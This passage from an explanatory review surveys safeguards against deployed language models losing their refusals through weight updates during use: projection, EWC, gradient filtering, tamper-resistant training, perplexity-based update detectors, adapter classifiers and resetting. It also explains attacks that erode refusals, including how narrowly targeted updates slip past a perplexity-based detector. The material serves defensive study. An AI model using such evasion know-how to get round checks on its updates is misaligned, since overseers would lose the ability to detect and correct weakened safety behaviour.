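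Projection accounted for most of the improvement, raising the score after three subjects from 43.6 to 82.4. The penalty and the repairs added the rest. The score still fell by about two points per subject, with no sign of levelling off. This may be because, as *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues, updates perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety can still bend towards them. More subjects might also use up the directions left for new learning, although the team saw no sign of that after five.

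The training data in SafeAnchor's tests was all harmless. In Alssum and colleagues' results, A-GEM's projection looked nearly perfect until the training data contained harmful answers. SafeAnchor would need to be tested on such data too before a provider could rely on it against hostile users.

### Limiting which weights can change

Instead of protecting directions, a provider can protect individual weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the training loss:

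Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ_i,safe)²

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to each weight i in proportion to F_i, which measures how sensitive the safety-trained answers are to that weight. In Alssum and colleagues' tests with harmless training data, EWC reduced the attack success rate after mathematics training only from 66.0% to 44.8%. After code training, it reduced the rate from 46.4% to 8.7%, but the model scored 8.5% on a programming test, compared with 20.7% after ordinary training. In SafeAnchor's three-subject experiment, EWC raised the safety score only from 43.6 to 52.1.

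EWC and SafeAnchor both measure sensitivity from gradients, but EWC treats each weight separately while SafeAnchor looks for combinations of weights. Refusals may depend on combinations that weight-by-weight penalties protect poorly. This would fit Arditi and colleagues' finding of a refusal direction spread over many activations.

Training only an adapter did not stop Antonelli and colleagues' attacks. Safe LoRA, which projects a finished adapter towards directions associated with safety, gave uneven results. When 10% of the training answers were harmful, it cut the attack success rate from 86.9% to 35.5% after code training, but only from 78.3% to 72.4% after film-review training.

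Limiting how much fine-tuning could change the first five tokens of an answer worked much better in Qi and colleagues' experiments. But a service that trains only on users' messages can't use this method, because its training data contains no answers.

### Leaving out the most disruptive examples

Bach and colleagues found that harmless examples with the largest gradients weakened refusals most, so their safeguard, which needs no safety data, leaves those examples out. In each batch, it drops examples with an unusually high or low loss, then trains on the remaining examples whose gradients are closest to the median, keeping 20% of the batch.

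The table shows attack success rates averaged over four stages of training on harmless tasks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Mid-sized gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |
| Separate directions for each task (O-LoRA) | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
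| Protecting important weights (EWC) | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |

Random selection accounts for part of the improvement, especially in Llama, but selection by gradient did much better. Choosing the smallest gradients was safer still, though it lowered task scores by one or two points. Safety also varied widely between stages. For Llama with mid-sized gradients, the standard deviation was 17.3 points, so the model was probably much less safe after some tasks than its average.

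Shrinking large gradients to a fixed limit helped much less, lowering Qwen2.5's rate only to 31.2%. So the problem seems to come from both the kind of example and the size of the step. Answers in the large-gradient examples averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the middle group.

The method has two weaknesses for updates during use. It filters examples by gradient size rather than content, and the team tested it only on harmless data, so a harmful text with an ordinary gradient might well pass. It may also conflict with an update rule such as TLM, which favours badly predicted messages. These tend to have large gradients, so filtering them out might remove much of the data the service is meant to learn from.

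### What a service could afford after each message

These safeguards were designed for training runs of hundreds or thousands of steps. The last column of the table is a judgement based on how each safeguard works, because none of these studies tested them on single-message updates.

| Safeguard | Data needed | Extra work | After every message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay (Alssum and colleagues) | 50 to 500 stored refusals | Training on some of them at every step | Plausible |
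| Projection (SafeAnchor) | 500 safety examples | 17.8% more time per step, plus about 12 minutes to find the directions | Plausible if the directions stay fixed |
| Testing and repair (SafeAnchor) | 200 harmful requests and the safety examples | About 5 minutes per test and 5 more per repair | No |
| Selection by gradient (Bach and colleagues) | A batch of examples to compare | 51% more computation | Not with a single message |

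SafeAnchor normally recalculates its protected directions after each subject. Without this step, the safety score after three subjects was 80.1 instead of 85.2. Calculating the directions once, before release, might therefore give up only a little protection, at least until many updates had moved the weights far. Selection by gradient has no median to use when only one message arrives, but a provider could compare the message with earlier traffic.

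Slower services, such as Cursor with its five-hourly checkpoints, would have time for every safeguard in the table.

### Training the original model to resist later updates

A provider could avoid most of this work during use if the model withstood updates from the start. Tamper-resistant training, which Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues proposed in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), aims at this. It simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the starting weights so that the safeguard still works afterwards. In simplified form, it looks for weights θ that minimise

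average over attacks A of L_safe(A(θ)) + L_useful(θ)

A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. L_safe is high if the safeguard has failed by then, and L_useful is high if the model has lost its ordinary abilities. Bakman and colleagues used the same idea in reverse to make their fragile models.

The method was meant for open models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retested such defences and found them less durable than reported. Small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed, could break a defence that had seemed to hold. Durability is difficult to achieve because training covers only a sample of attacks, while an attacker with the weights can try any data and settings.

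A service that updates its own model is in a better position to keep refusals intact, because it chooses the learning rate, the number of steps and the weights that change, while users control only the text. It could therefore simulate its real update rule during training. This narrows the problem, but the evidence so far doesn't show whether the narrower problem can be solved.

Guo, Wu and Yiu also tested a related method, Vaccine, which trains the original model to be less sensitive to small disturbances in its internal representations. They applied it once, before the first subject. After three subjects, the safety score was 58.9, compared with 43.6 for unprotected training and 85.2 for SafeAnchor, while the average score on the subjects fell from 62.7 to 58.6. Vaccine adds no computation to each update, but most of the loss of safety still occurred in this test.

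### Checking the weights after an update

A provider can also let the update happen and then decide whether to use the result. Antonelli and colleagues built a detector on the idea that an update that weakens refusals should make harmful answers more probable. The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful requests with the beginnings of willing answers. For each pair i, it measures how far the update lowered the perplexity of the answer, and combines the results into one score:

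D_i = perplexity before − perplexity after

d = mean of D / standard deviation of D

If d exceeds a threshold set for that model, the provider rejects the update. The detector never looks at the user's data.

The team tested the detector on four models after five training steps on example pairs. They set each threshold with half of the updates and tested it on the other half. The detector caught every adversarial update and wrongly flagged at most 2% of the updates on ordinary instructions and maths problems. Each check takes two extra passes over the private set and a matching comparison set of 100 maths questions.

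The test suits the detector well because the attack trained the models on willing openings in reply to harmful requests, and the detector uses its private set to measure the probability of similar openings. The evaluation did not cover training on the prompt alone or on a chosen opening. It also counted an update as harmless if its data was harmless, even if the model then stopped refusing harmful requests. Antonelli and colleagues warn that an attacker who learned or guessed the private set could probably evade the detector.

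Feng and colleagues then tried the detector on Qwen3-8B, using updates that had built up over a conversation. It flagged none of the 100 attack sessions, including the 73 in which the final request succeeded. After they chose a new threshold using half of the sessions, the detector still flagged none of the attacks in the other half.

Much of this failure comes from the score, because d measures how consistently perplexity falls across the set. If an update makes one of the 100 harmful answers much more probable and leaves the other 99 unchanged, the mean fall is a hundredth of that answer's fall and the standard deviation is a tenth of it, so d is 0.1 however large the fall. If perplexity fell by the same amount for some answers and did not change for the rest, it would have to fall for about 38 of the 100 before d passed the original threshold of 0.77. Feng and colleagues' adapters mostly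 affected the request in their own conversation, so they were unlikely to trigger an alarm.

The team also scored each update separately and took the highest score in the session. With the original threshold, this flagged 80% of the attacks but also 81% of 400 harmless conversations. A harmless session has eleven chances to set off a false alarm, one for each update. A tiny fall in perplexity can also produce a high score if the fall is nearly the same for every answer. With a stricter threshold, chosen to limit false alarms to 5% in the calibration sessions, the detector caught only 6 of the 50 remaining attacks and flagged 5 of the 200 remaining harmless conversations.

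This kind of detector can therefore detect a broad shift towards compliance but can miss a change confined to one subject. A larger private set might cover more subjects, but averaging over the whole set would still hide a change in a small part of it.

Weights can be inspected without running the model. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for one Llama model with three billion weights. Some were trained on good answers, some were trained to prefer harmful or unhelpful answers, and some were made by calculating a chosen change and writing it straight into the adapter. Paul measured the size, shape and direction of each adapter's changes and trained a simple classifier on those measurements.

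The classifier gave every altered adapter a higher suspicion score than every healthy one (an AUC of 1.00, where guessing gives 0.5). Models whose adapters scored higher also tended to comply with harmful requests more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72 across 24 adapters.

However, the healthy adapters and those trained to prefer bad answers came from different training methods, so the classifier may partly have recognised the method. It also separated harmful from unhelpful training when the method was the same, but that test had only five adapters. When Paul trained the classifier on one way of making bad adapters and tested it on the calculated ones, the AUC was 0.00, meaning it rated every calculated adapter as healthier than every trained one.

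A service with a single update rule might avoid that failure, because all its adapters would come from the same method. But even Paul's shortest runs took 50 steps, so the results don't show whether one or two steps on a message would change an adapter in a recognisable way.

### Correcting the answer instead

Some safeguards, such as filters on a model's output, leave the weights alone and act when the model answers.

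*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) presents a method that steers the model towards a safer answer without changing its weights. It adjusts the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token of the prompt. The method makes small random changes to the embeddings, generates an answer for each changed version and uses a moderation service to score how harmful each answer is. It uses the scores to estimate which adjustment would reduce the harm, then repeats the process, usually no more than twice.

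On five chat models with 1 billion to 20 billion weights, this method removed nearly every answer that the moderation service flagged. The adjustments were so small that the embeddings still corresponded to the original words. The harm scores of answers that were already safe did not rise. But the same moderation service guided the search and measured its success, so the method may be tuned to that service's particular standards. The experiments used fixed weights and answers of 128 tokens. Each round also requires generating several complete answers, which would make a chat service slower and more expensive.

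The method might still help after a weight update, because it responds to what the updated model writes. It would not stop later updates from weakening the model's refusals further.

### Resetting and isolating updates

Discarding an update takes the least effort of any safeguard and, within its limits, is the most reliable. Restoring the original weights returns the model to the version the developer tested, so damage can't build up. This works whatever the user typed and doesn't require judging what is harmful.

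Restoring the original weights after each answer does not change the answer that the updated model has already given, which is why Antonelli and colleagues' attacks succeeded despite this defense.

Resetting the weights partway through a conversation also removes little of the risk, as Feng and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-8B showed, unless the provider clears both the transcript and any notes saved from it.

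Isolating updates by giving each user or session its own adapter prevents a hostile user from changing the answers that others receive. Adapters are small enough to make this practical, though the provider has to store and load many of them. But isolation doesn't stop a user who wants harmful answers for themselves, because their updates still weaken the model they use.

Both measures also restrict what the service can learn. Few-shot test-time training loses little, because each adapter serves a single task, but a method such as TLM would lose what it had learned from earlier users. A company model trained on a team's documents has to share its updates within that team, so one member's text could still affect the answers colleagues receive.
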